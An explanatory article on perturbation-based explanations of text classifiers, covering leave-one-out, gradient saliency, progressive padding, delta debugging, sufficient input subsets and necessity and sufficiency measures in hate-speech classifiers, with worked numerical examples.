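# Input-perturbation explanations for text classifiers: padding, masking and saliency, and whether they reveal the features a model uses

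## What is an input-perturbation explanation of a text classifier?

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review. Most current classifiers are neural networks with at least a hundred million parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters why a particular text got its label. To produce an input-perturbation explanation, an investigator changes the text, runs the classifier again, and infers from the change in the output which parts of the text mattered.

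Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, used RoBERTa, a language model that they had trained further to sort film-review sentences by sentiment. Such a model takes a row of tokens, which are usually words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and outputs a probability for each label, called its confidence in that label. RoBERTa correctly labelled the review fragment "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative, with confidence close to 1. Someone who knows English might reasonably guess that this confidence depended on "condescending" or "forced", but checking that guess requires measuring the model.

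### Leave-one-out

The simplest measurement is to take out one token and look at the confidence again. Write $x$ for the text, $y$ for the label the classifier chose, $f(y \mid x)$ for its confidence in that label, and $x_{-i}$ for the text without token $i$. The importance of the token is then

$$f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i}).$$

Leave-one-out scores a token by how much the classifier's confidence in its decision falls when that token is deleted or replaced. A positive score means that the token supported the decision, and a negative score means that the token counted against it. Harbecke and Alt credit this difference of probabilities to a 2008 paper by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko. In Harbecke and Alt's review fragment, the largest score under deletion was 1 after rounding, so deleting a single token took the confidence in "negative" from about 1 to about 0. When an unknown-word symbol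 replaced the token, the largest score was only 0.35, which suggests that the replacement rule, meaning what is put in the token's place, can decide the result.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) gives a less tidy example from an audit of decision models, a recent kind of language model that returns label probabilities in one pass and writes no text. One hospital note describes a man with "sudden facial droop and slurred speech" and says that he wears glasses for reading and came by ambulance at a relative's insistence. The model gave the label "immediate" a probability of 0.987. Removing "minutes" lowered that probability by 0.008, the highest leave-one-out score, and removing "droop" lowered it by 0.007. "Glasses" and "arrived" tied for third at 0.005, and "insistence" came fifth.

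The reading glasses presumably had little to do with the prediction. The note contains several signs of a stroke, and when any one of them is removed, the others keep the classifier's confidence high, so the scores are tiny and their order is close to noise. Measuring the change in probability makes this worse. In Delaunay's example, a removal cuts the log-odds (the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement) from 4.5 to 2.8, a large loss of evidence, but the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943.

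Leave-one-out needs one model run per token, plus one for the intact text. The stroke note has 44 words, so it needs 45 runs, which take about six seconds at the speed Delaunay measured for that model on other short texts (roughly 0.13 seconds a run). A long document and a model with 70 billion parameters require much more computation. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, cut this computation by a factor of more than 300 in the best case, but the resulting scores are approximate. They reused the computation for everything before the removed passage, discarded low-scoring paragraphs before looking at single sentences, and used a small model from the same family in place of the large one. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that the number of model evaluations needed for a fixed error does not grow with the length of the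 text, under a condition they call stability. Stability roughly means that the output responds smoothly as tokens fade out. Each evaluation takes more computation than a plain run, though, because it also computes derivatives.

### The gradient shortcut

An older shortcut needs access to the inside of the network but hardly any computation. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, its embedding $e_i$. The gradient of the confidence with respect to that embedding, $\nabla_{e_i} f(y \mid x)$, is the rate at which the confidence would move if one nudged each of those numbers. For a small nudge, the change in confidence is about the nudge multiplied by the gradient, number by number, and added up. Now treat the removal of the word as a nudge that takes its embedding all the way to zero:

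$$f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x \text{ with } e_i = 0) \approx e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} f(y \mid x).$$

The right-hand side is called gradient times input. One forward and one backward pass through the network compute it for every token. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, derived the same kind of product for the model's training loss and used it to pick out informative sentences in film reviews. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) instead used the absolute values of the derivatives, which measure how sensitive the output is to a word, regardless of whether the word raises or lowers it.

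Deleting a word is more than a small change to the input, so the gradient can miss its effect. On the "condescending" fragment, the largest gradient-times-input score was 0.00011, whereas deletion had given 1. When the classifier's confidence is near 1, the gradient is almost zero, even if deleting one word would sharply lower that confidence. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, call this saturation and describe a common fix, Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradients at many points on a straight line from a blank input to the real one. Its largest score on the fragment was 0.68.

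However, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, report that when they used the gradient to find the least important word at each step, it picked the same words as an exhaustive leave-one-out search. Their models were older than RoBERTa. The two results are compatible, because the gradient can rank words correctly even when it badly misjudges the size of each word's effect.

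A saliency map displays one score per token. Bastings and Filippova sort the ways of making one into gradient methods, propagation methods (which pass the output score back through the network layer by layer) and occlusion methods, which remove something from the input. They argue against using attention weights, partly because these measure how much the model draws on each position at one point in the computation, when that position's representation may already include information from other tokens. The discussion below covers occlusion methods, which need only the model's inputs and outputs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose leave-one-out for this reason in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, since companies often have access to a model only through someone else's interface. Occlusion methods still rely on assumptions. According to Sarpong and Commey (2026),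 in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, all methods of this general type do, because each has to settle questions such as what it means for a feature to be absent.

### Erasing words from film reviews

The early statement of the approach for text is Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They erased single numbers from word embeddings, units inside the network, and whole words. Their importance score differs from plain leave-one-out. Let $S$ be minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so that $S$ is near zero when the model is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong. The importance of a word is the relative change in $S$ on erasing it, averaged over a set $E$ of examples:

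$$I(w) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in E} \frac{S(e \text{ without } w) - S(e)}{S(e)}.$$

(The paper's printed formula reverses the two terms in the numerator, which would give useful words negative scores, but its tables follow the convention used here.) The score has no upper limit, and its minimum is −1, which occurs when an erasure removes all of the model's error.

They compared three recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and carry a summary forward. The RNN is the plain version, the LSTM adds gates that control what the summary keeps, and the bidirectional LSTM processes the text in both directions. All three learned to rate sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive.

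| | Plain RNN | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on sentences | 0.453 | 0.501 | 0.526 |
| Importance of "greatest" | 0.742 | 5.593 | 9.463 |
| Importance of "worst" | 0.967 | 4.698 | 7.739 |
| Importance of "disaster" | 0.021 | 3.362 | 3.728 |
| Importance of "love" | 0.999 | 1.786 | 1.678 |
| Importance of "hated" | 4.338 | 3.512 | 6.557 |

Removing a sentiment word usually affects the more accurate networks more, with exceptions such as "hated". Li and colleagues suggest that the gates help a network focus on such words. They may be right, but the formula alone could produce some of the pattern, because it divides by $S$, which is tiny when a network is nearly certain of the right answer. The same loss of evidence therefore gives a larger value for a better network.

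A negative score means that erasing the word reduced the network's error. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which human annotators had marked as very positive, "bonehead" scored −0.82 in the bidirectional LSTM, so erasing it removed 82 percent of the error. If the network had given the correct label a probability of 0.10, that score would mean that erasing the word raised the probability to about 0.66. "Skip" scored −0.83 in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", and "revelatory" scored −0.90 in a negative review that praised one performance. Each of these words usually signals the opposite sentiment to that of the sentence it appears in. Li and colleagues used such lists to diagnose errors, and found that irony and concessions ("flat, but with...") were among the recurring causes.

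Li and colleagues measure a word's effect on the score for the correct label, while leave-one-out as defined above uses the label that the classifier chose. If "bonehead" pushed the network into a wrong answer, leave-one-out would give the word a positive score, because the word supported the decision. Both measures are legitimate, but someone asking what a decision rested on wants the one for the chosen label.

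### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of explanations that are easy to confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

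Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system to show that an explanation can be useful and convincing without being faithful. It highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the odd ones, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights carry no information about which tokens the classifier used. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human annotations of which words ought to matter have the same problem.

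Delaunay's audit contains a milder, real example. In one of the smaller models, 55 percent of leave-one-out's top-ranked words fell inside the clinically relevant sentences of the hospital notes. For LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that delete many different groups of words and fit a weighted sum to the results, the figures were 50 and 48 percent. Leave-one-out's highlights looked best, but the rankings from LIME and KernelSHAP better predicted how the model's confidence fell when Delaunay removed words in order of their scores.

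Stability is a different check and is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues made small edits to texts and tested whether the top-scoring word stayed the same. For BERT and RoBERTa it changed in 47 percent of cases, and the rate was practically the same when the predicted label did not change. Jacovi and Goldberg find a working assumption in the literature that similar inputs with similar outputs should get similar explanations, and 47 percent is bad by that standard. But the rate ranged from about 3 percent for synonyms and paraphrases to 83 percent for deleted words, and after a deletion the model may really rely on something else.

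Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be perfectly faithful, so they propose judging faithfulness by degree. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) allows for degrees in its definition, which requires the scores to predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens under a stated family of changes to the model or its input. It also requires validity, and argues that perturbation methods fail this condition because the altered text is out of distribution.

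### Ordinary text and damaged text

An input is in-distribution if it resembles the model's training data and out-of-distribution if it does not. The model's output on an out-of-distribution input may be a poor guide to how the model handles ordinary text.

Deleting words can easily produce the second sort. Harbecke and Alt imagine a classifier that treats every ungrammatical sentence as negative. Removing "masterpiece" from "It's a masterpiece" lowers its confidence in "positive", but so would removing a word with no sentiment if that made the sentence ungrammatical. Instead of being deleted, a word can be replaced with a mask token or a padding token. A mask token marks a hidden word, which some models learn to guess during training. A padding token is filler that makes texts the same length so that they can be processed in a batch, and the software normally stops it from affecting the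 result.

Neither is automatically safe. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that models trained with a mask token usually have 12 or 15 percent of a text hidden during training, while tests of explanations hide up to 100 percent. They add that a model is likely to become worse at handling the mask token when it is later trained for a particular task. Many other language models have no mask token, which is why Delaunay deleted words by default.

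### Three claims about a highlighted word

People draw at least three conclusions from highlighted tokens, and each needs its own evidence. The narrowest is that the model's output depends on those tokens. Leave-one-out tests this directly by removing one token at a time and checking whether the model's confidence falls.

To say that these tokens suffice is to make a claim about the model's output when all the other tokens are removed. The claim can be true even when the output barely depends on any single word. No word in the stroke note scored even 0.01, yet when Delaunay kept only the top-scoring words of such hospital notes, a smaller model was sometimes more confident than it was on the full text.

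A feature is a property that the model represents in its activations, such as negation or the fact that a patient is having a stroke, so saying that the model uses a feature is a claim about its internals. Deleting the word "droop" could lower two classifiers' confidence by exactly the same amount, even if one represents stroke and the other has only learned that "droop" tends to go with "immediate".

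## How does progressive padding find the smallest portion of text that keeps the decision?

Leave-one-out removes one word at a time, so it cannot show which words would be enough without the rest. Finding those words requires removing most of the text. Progressive padding does this by replacing more and more of the text with filler until the classifier's output changes. The name is only a description, and several published methods use the same procedure under other names. They differ mainly in the order in which they remove words, which affects how many times the model must run and which words are left.

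Let $S$ be a set of tokens, $x_S$ the text with only those tokens left and filler everywhere else, and $f(x_S)$ the classifier's confidence in the label it gave to the full text. The investigator picks a threshold $\tau$ and counts the decision as kept when the confidence is at least $\tau$. A minimal sufficient portion then satisfies

$$f(x_S) \ge \tau \quad \text{and} \quad f(x_{S \setminus \{i\}}) < \tau \ \text{ for every token } i \text{ in } S.$$

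The portion keeps the decision by itself, and removing any one of its tokens changes the decision. It may still not be the smallest such portion in the text, because a different set of words might be shorter. Finding the smallest one for certain can mean testing every subset. The 44-word stroke note has about 17.6 trillion subsets, so at 0.13 seconds a run, testing them all would take about 72,000 years.

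### Padding from one end

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives each word a fixed contribution to the log-odds of "positive" and adds them up. Filler contributes nothing. The contributions for an invented five-word review are as follows.

| dull | plot | but | great | acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.2 | 0 | +2.0 | +0.5 |

They sum to 0.8, which is a confidence of 0.69. Let the threshold be 0.65.

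When padding from the left, removing "dull" raises the confidence to 0.91, and removing "plot" as well raises it to 0.92. Removing "but" changes nothing. Removing "great" lowers the confidence to 0.62, below the threshold, so the procedure stops with "great acting". Padding from the right amounts to classifying shorter and shorter openings of the review. It fails at the first step, because the confidence without "acting" is 0.57. An investigator who padded only from the right would therefore report that the decision needs all five words. Neither answer is minimal, because "great" alone keeps the decision, with a confidence of 0.88.

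The text that remains also depends on the threshold. At 0.6 instead of 0.65, padding from the left would go one step further and leave only "acting", the weaker of the two positive words.

Padding from one end needs at most one model run per token. A binary search would need only about six runs for the stroke note, but it is reliable only if the confidence crosses the threshold exactly once as more tokens are padded, and nobody knows in advance whether it will.

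### Splitting the text where the output moves

Padding a long text token by token wastes a lot of computation, because most of the text may not matter. *Believe The HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021) introduced hierarchical perturbation, a saliency method for images that starts with large regions. It covers one region at a time and records how far the model's confidence falls. It then sets a cut-off halfway between the lowest and highest scores so far, splits only the regions above it into smaller overlapping ones, and covers those in turn. On one collection of photographs, this took 0.94 seconds per image, against 26 seconds for RISE, a method that covers random patches thousands of times. Hierarchical perturbation was one percentage point less accurate than RISE at pointing to the object in the picture.

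The same search works on text if a region is a chunk of consecutive tokens. Suppose it splits the text in half, then keeps halving the chunks that matter, without overlap. If a single token matters, only one chunk per level needs splitting, so a text of $n$ tokens takes about $2\log_2 n$ model runs. If every token matters, the search splits every chunk, which takes about $2n$ runs, or $4n$ if chunks overlap by half. It can therefore need several times as many runs as leave-one-out, but it saves runs when a few words in a long text largely determine the decision.

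Rumbelow (2024) announced *PIZZA*, an open-source library from Leap Laboratories that scores tokens for language models that users can reach only through an interface. The library offers both hierarchical perturbation and plain token-by-token replacement. In one demonstration, GPT-3.5 answered a puzzle about an apple in a box labelled "pencils". The word "apple" scored 0.36, and "word", from the instruction to answer in one word, scored 0.31, while the first mention of the box scored 0.08. Long stretches of the prompt share a single score, presumably because the search never split those chunks.

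The method depends on a chunk's score being a fair guide to the words inside it. Liu and colleagues found some evidence for this on questions that a language model answered from several paragraphs, where a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. But a chunk that contains one strong word for the label and one against it can score near zero, and the search then drops both. Cooper and colleagues point out that the method also misses cases where two distant parts matter more together than separately, because it covers one place at a time. The stroke note is probably such a case. If each half contains signs of a stroke, covering either half may barely change the model's confidence. Because the cut-off is relative, the search would still continue into whichever half changed the output slightly more.

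Each run of hierarchical perturbation tests what happens when a chunk is missing from an otherwise complete text, so the method also doesn't show whether that chunk alone would be enough to keep the decision. An investigator looking for a sufficient portion can use the scores to choose the order of padding, but still has to pad the text to find that portion.

### Delta debugging

Software engineers had a similar problem long before text classifiers were common. A program crashes on a large input, and they want the smallest piece of the input that still crashes it. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, automated the search with an algorithm called delta debugging. To use it on a classifier, one replaces "the program still crashes" with "the classifier still gives the same label". The search then goes like this:

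1. Split the text into two chunks and test each chunk alone. If one of them keeps the decision, throw away the rest and start again with that chunk.
2. If no chunk is enough alone, remove one chunk at a time and test what remains. If the remainder keeps the decision, continue with the remainder.
3. If that fails too, split the text into twice as many chunks and try again.
4. Stop when the chunks are single tokens and none can go.

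On "dull plot but great acting", the search might test "dull plot but" (0.15), then "great acting" (0.92), then "great" (0.88), and stop after three runs. The result always passes the one-token test for a minimal sufficient portion, because the search stops only after trying to remove each remaining token. In a draft of the paper, *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, Zeller proves that the search needs at most $2\log_2 n$ tests in the best case, when one token determines the decision, and $n^2 + 3n$ in the worst. For the 44-word note, these limits are about 11 and 2,068.

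A shrunken text can keep its label for a different reason from the full text, and checking only the label won't reveal the difference. The draft also describes a similar problem in software testing, where Zeller fed random characters to old Unix programs and shrank the inputs that crashed them. Two or three characters were often enough to crash one text formatter, but they triggered a different bug from the original input. When he required the crash to happen at the same place in the program, the shortest inputs had more than fifty characters.

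Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, applied delta debugging to neural networks that read program code. One task was to predict the name of a method, a small named unit of a program, from its body. The network Code2Vec correctly predicted the name "onCreate" for a method from an Android app. The search removed everything related to Android and the keyword showing that the method extends an inherited one, leaving only a call to another method named onCreate in the body. The network might have relied on knowledge of Android when it read the full program, but it evidently did not need that knowledge to predict the name.

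The network's confidence stayed at 0.98 or above for the first 13 steps, dropped to 0.46 by step 18, and was back up to 0.86 by step 27, after the search had removed a stray semicolon and some more characters. The search continued despite the dip because Rabin and colleagues required only that the network still predict "onCreate". A search that required a confidence of at least 0.5 would have rejected the program at step 18.

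The 2021 preprint of *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models Through Program Simplification* reports how many tests the search needs on average. Methods in the naming task averaged 76 tokens, which would require about 6,000 tests in the worst case. For Code2Vec, the search generated an average of about 351 candidates per method. Code2Vec requires grammatical code, and only 37 of the candidates were grammatical, so the search could discard the rest without running the network. It removed about 62 percent of the tokens it was allowed to remove. For two networks that detect misused variables and accept ungrammatical code, it removed 94 and 89 percent. The search shortened inputs about as much when the prediction was wrong (65 percent) as when it was correct (63 percent), so a short sufficient portion does not indicate that the prediction is right.

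Each search took 106 seconds on average for Code2Vec and 3 to 4 seconds for the networks that look for misused variables. *Diet Code Is Healthy* (2022), which presents a competing way to shorten programs, criticizes the search for taking hundreds of hours on 10,000 functions. At 106 seconds each, 10,000 searches would take about 295 hours.

### Sufficient input subsets

Delta debugging accepts any cut that keeps the label, without checking whether another cut would be better. The algorithm in *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) compares all possible cuts at every step. It looks for "sufficient input subsets" and has three parts.

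BackSelect uses greedy backward selection. It starts with the full text, tries masking each remaining token in turn, and keeps the mask that leaves the classifier's confidence in its decision highest. It puts the masked token on a stack and repeats until it has masked every token.

FindSIS then starts from the fully masked text and restores tokens from the top of the stack, beginning with the last one masked. It stops as soon as the confidence reaches $\tau$. The restored tokens are the first sufficient input subset.

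SIScollection masks that subset permanently and runs BackSelect and FindSIS again on the tokens that are left. Each round yields another subset that shares no tokens with the earlier ones. The search ends when the leftover tokens together no longer reach the threshold. (Zeller suggests the same kind of repetition for finding further causes of a crash.)

On the five-word review, BackSelect masks "dull" first, then "plot", "but", "acting" and "great". The confidence goes from 0.69 to 0.91, then 0.92, 0.92, 0.88 and 0.5. FindSIS restores "great", which brings the confidence to 0.88, and stops. The other four words together score 0.23, so the collection contains only one subset, the word "great".

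For a text with $p$ tokens, BackSelect tries $p$ masks at the first step, $p-1$ at the second, and so on, for a total of $p(p+1)/2$ runs of the model. Finding $k$ subsets therefore takes on the order of $p^2k$ runs. The runs within one step are independent, so a graphics processor can batch them, and the number of batches grows only in proportion to $pk$.

| Procedure | Model runs for $n$ tokens | For 44 tokens | Left of the five-word review |
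|---|---|---|---|
| Padding from the left | up to $n$ | up to 44 | "great acting" |
| Padding from the right | up to $n$ | up to 44 | the whole review |
| Hierarchical perturbation | about $2\log_2 n$ to $4n$ | about 11 to 176 | a ranking of words |
| Delta debugging | about $2\log_2 n$ to $n^2+3n$ | about 11 to 2,068 | "great" |
| Backward selection, first subset | $n(n+1)/2$ | 990 | "great" |

At 0.13 seconds a run, one backward sweep of the stroke note would take a little over two minutes.

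#### What the algorithm guarantees

Carter and colleagues set three criteria for a collection of subsets $S_1, \dots, S_K$:

1. Each subset is sufficient: $f(x_{S_k}) \ge \tau$.
2. No smaller set inside any $S_k$ is sufficient.
3. The tokens outside all the subsets are not sufficient: $f(x_R) < \tau$, where $R$ is the set of those tokens.

The paper's first proposition is that masking any one token of a subset FindSIS returns takes the confidence below $\tau$, and that no smaller set on BackSelect's path keeps the decision. Suppose FindSIS returned four tokens. It had already tried the last three tokens on the stack, and the confidence was below $\tau$. BackSelect had chosen those three because masking the fourth left the confidence highest, so masking any of the others instead would also take it below $\tau$.

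This is a weaker guarantee than criterion 2 requires, because masking two tokens at once might still keep the decision. Take an invented review, "great, not bad", with a threshold of 0.65, where "not bad" scores 0.60, "great bad" 0.55, "great not" 0.20, and "great" alone 0.88. BackSelect removes "great" first, because "not bad" is the highest-scoring pair, and so it never tests "great" alone. If "not" and "bad" both score low alone, FindSIS has to restore all three words, even though "great" would have been enough.

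The second proposition is that masking the whole collection takes the confidence below $\tau$, as criterion 3 requires, provided the collection does not cover the whole text. Carter and colleagues also describe the collection as complete, meaning that no further sufficient subset exists outside it, but this can fail when the text contains evidence against the label. If the contribution of "acting" in the five-word review rises from 0.5 to 0.7, "acting" alone scores 0.67 and is sufficient. But once the algorithm has masked "great", the other four words together score 0.27 because they include "dull", so the search stops without reporting "acting".

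For some simple classifiers, the algorithm gives exactly the right result. When the classifier's score is the maximum of several detectors' scores, each detector depends on its own group of words, and each group is enough on its own, the algorithm returns one subset per group. When the score is the minimum, so that every detector must reach the threshold, it returns a single subset containing all the groups. If the fully masked text already reaches the threshold, the algorithm returns nothing, because no word is responsible for the decision.

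#### Why the search goes on after the first failure

Carter and colleagues mask everything before they build the subset, because the confidence can fall below the threshold and then recover. A simpler rule would stop masking at the first drop below the threshold and report the last text that passed. Input reduction, a related method that Feng and colleagues used, roughly follows this rule, and it often leaves remainders that make no sense to people.

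The BackSelect paper gives an example with a handwritten digit 9 and a confidence threshold of 0.7. As BackSelect masked more pixels, the network's confidence fell below the threshold, then rose again. Stopping at the first drop would have left a large, cluttered set of pixels. The full sweep found a much smaller set, with a confidence of 0.704, in which the shape was easier to recognise. The onCreate search had a similar dip, from 0.98 to 0.46 and back. So a drop in confidence halfway through a search may only mean that the network handled that particular damaged input badly.

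### Beer reviews and DNA

Carter and colleagues trained an LSTM on 70,000 beer reviews to predict the reviewer's aroma score on a scale from 0 to 1. They masked a word by replacing its embedding with the average embedding of the vocabulary, because deleting the word or using the padding token changed the predictions more. Predictions above 0.85 counted as positive. The median sufficient subset was 3.9 percent of the review, and most reviews had one or two.

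They also ranked the words with other methods and applied FindSIS to each ranking. Integrated Gradients needed 7.7 percent of the text to keep the decision and LIME needed 7.2 percent, but both needed more than 80 percent in their worst cases. A leave-one-out ranking needed 5.1 percent, and its worst case was 18.3 percent, against 17.3 for backward selection. That is a small loss, given that leave-one-out takes one run per word and backward selection takes thousands of runs for a hundred-word review. Reviews are probably an easy case for leave-one-out, though, and it might do worse on a text with many interchangeable cues, like the stroke note.

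Human annotators had marked the sentences about aroma in some of the reviews. The LSTM often did not keep its decision when given only those sentences. For one review, the prediction fell from 0.93 on the full text to about 0.62 on the marked sentences, because the network had relied on words elsewhere in the review.

The subsets were most informative when Carter and colleagues used them to compare the LSTM with a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short runs of words. The CNN was trained on the same task and was almost as accurate. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.741 with the reviewers' scores on new reviews, against 0.756 for the LSTM. Carter and colleagues pooled the subsets from both networks and grouped the similar ones. Groups such as "very nice" and "delicious", which praises the taste or the beer in general, came entirely from the CNN, while 70 percent of a group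 around "complex aroma" came from the LSTM. When they fed one network the other's subsets, it typically did not reach the same decision.

So two classifiers with nearly equal accuracy can need different words, and a test set drawn from the same reviews would not reveal the difference. Rabin and colleagues found something similar in code, where two networks identified the same misused variable in a function. For one network, the search kept mainly the place where the error occurs. For the other, it kept mainly an odd assignment on a later line.

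In the DNA experiment, known binding patterns provided something close to a correct answer against which to check the explanations. A transcription factor is a protein that attaches to DNA at places with a characteristic short pattern, called its motif. Carter and colleagues used 422 datasets, each from a separate experiment on a transcription factor, and trained a CNN on each to predict whether the protein binds to a given stretch of 101 DNA letters. They extracted sufficient subsets from the sequences with the top 10 percent of predictions and compared them with the motifs in a public database. The subsets matched the known motifs more closely than the other methods' selections did, and the difference was statistically clear for every method. The subsets mostly formed short continuous sequences, even though nothing in the algorithm favours neighbouring letters.

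This is good evidence that the method works on those networks, assuming they learned the biology. Carter and colleagues argue that the networks must have, because they predict binding so accurately. If some had instead learned another pattern that happens to accompany binding, a faithful method would have reported that pattern and scored badly.

### The missing evidence against the decision

The classifier is 0.69 confident that "dull plot but great acting" is positive, compared with 0.88 for "great" alone and 0.92 for "great acting" alone. Someone who saw only the sufficient portion would think this was an easy case, even though "dull" nearly changed the result.

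Every search for a small sufficient portion tends to leave out words that count against the label, because removing them makes the decision easier to keep. Carter and colleagues prove that no such subset contains a word that counts against the decision when the classifier adds up contributions, as in the invented example. With the LSTM, they found that the first words BackSelect masked were generally evidence against the label. The order of removal therefore contains information about these words that the final subset leaves out. An investigator could report the sufficient portion together with the words whose removal raised the confidence, without any extra computation.

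Another remedy is to change the definition. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) requires the output on the kept tokens to be close to the original output, instead of merely above a threshold. Let $f_S(x)$ be the average output when the tokens in $S$ stay fixed and random draws from some reference distribution replace the others. The set $S$ is $\varepsilon$-sufficient if

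$$\rho\big(f(x),\, f_S(x)\big) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\rho$ measures the distance between two outputs. On this definition "great" is not a good summary of the review, because 0.88 is too far above 0.69. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and filler takes the place of the random draws, the smallest sufficient set is "dull great acting", which scores 0.73. The word against the decision is back. The price is a longer explanation, and one that depends on the choice of $\varepsilon$.

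### Sufficient and necessary portions

A necessary portion is a set of tokens whose removal from the full text changes the decision. With $\bar S$ for all the tokens outside $S$, and the same threshold as before,

$$S \text{ is sufficient if } f(x_S) \ge \tau, \qquad S \text{ is necessary if } f(x_{\bar S}) < \tau.$$

Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. In the five-word review, "acting" is necessary, because the confidence drops to 0.57 without it, but it is not sufficient, because it scores only 0.62 alone. In a review with two words that contribute +2.0 each, such as "superb" and "moving", either word alone scores 0.88, so each is sufficient. Neither is necessary, because the other remains when one is removed. Finding a short sufficient portion therefore does not show that the decision would change without it.

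A sufficient portion and a necessary one need not overlap. In the five-word review, "great" is sufficient and "acting" is necessary. This can happen because adding words to a sufficient portion may make it insufficient. For example, "dull" and "great" together score only 0.62. If every larger set that contains $S$ is also sufficient, then $S$ must share a token with every necessary portion. Otherwise, removing a necessary portion that shares no token with $S$ would leave all of $S$ in the text, and the decision would not change.

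*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* proves a version of this for its own definitions. It calls a set $\varepsilon$-necessary if removing it takes the output to within $\varepsilon$ of a baseline, which is the average output when none of the original tokens remain. This is stricter than requiring the decision to change, since a text's score can fall just below the threshold while most of the evidence is still there. The paper also proposes looking for one small set that does well on both sufficiency and necessity, by minimising a weighted average of the distance from the original output when only the set is kept and the distance from the baseline when the set is removed. If sufficiency has weight $\alpha$ and the weighted average is $\varepsilon$, the first distance is at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$ and the second is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\alpha)$.

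### Measuring both in hate-speech classifiers

*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) measures each word's necessity and sufficiency separately, as probabilities. In the paper's example, "I hate women", the word "women" should be necessary for a good classifier to label the sentence hate speech, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. But "women" should be far from sufficient, because most sentences that mention women are harmless.

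Let $c$ be a variant of the original text, $a$ the original word at position $i$, and $a'$ some other word. Write $h(c)$ for the label that the classifier gives to $c$, $y$ for "hateful" and $y'$ for "not hateful". Then

$$\text{necessity} = P\big(h(c_{i \leftarrow a'}) = y' \mid c_i = a,\ h(c) = y\big),$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = P\big(h(c_{i \leftarrow a}) = y \mid c_i = a',\ h(c) = y'\big).$$

A word's necessity is the chance that replacing it in a hateful variant makes the text harmless, and its sufficiency is the chance that inserting it into a harmless variant makes the text hateful.

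To estimate these, Balkır and colleagues blanked out random groups of words and had a language model fill the gaps. The groups always included the word being tested when they estimated necessity and never included it when they estimated sufficiency. They did not enforce the conditions after the bars exactly, because that would have taken too much computation. They trained the gap-filling model only on harmless text, because otherwise it might have written a hateful sentence around a kept word such as "women", which the classifier would have correctly flagged.

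They trained six classifiers on three datasets with two kinds of label each. "Hate" labels require an attack on a protected group, while "abuse" labels also cover insults to anyone else. They measured the words "women" and "Muslims" in openly hateful test sentences. Then they checked how often the classifiers wrongly flagged neutral or friendly sentences about each group, such as "I live with two Muslims".

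| Dataset and label | "women": necessity | "women": sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged | "Muslims": necessity | "Muslims": sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2% | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.54 | 0.34 | 2% | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.58 | 0.21 | 2% | 0.91 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.82 | 0.43 | 31% | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
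| Vidgen, hate | 0.96 | 0.71 | 36% | 0.97 | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.82 | 0.64 | 42% | 0.82 | 0.88 | 96% |

The word "Muslims" had high sufficiency in five of the six classifiers, meaning it was nearly enough to produce a hateful label, and those five flagged at least 78 percent of the harmless sentences about Muslims. Some link between high sufficiency and false alarms is expected, because estimating sufficiency means keeping the word and surrounding it with harmless text, and the handwritten test sentences do much the same. Still, the sufficiency scores came from hateful sentences that the classifiers had labelled correctly, where accuracy alone would have shown no problem.

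The classifier trained on Founta's hate labels labelled both "These women disgust me so much" and "These Muslims disgust me so much" as hateful. In the first sentence, "disgust" had a necessity of 0.96. In the second, the label depended little on "disgust", whose necessity was only 0.20, while "Muslims" had a sufficiency of 1.

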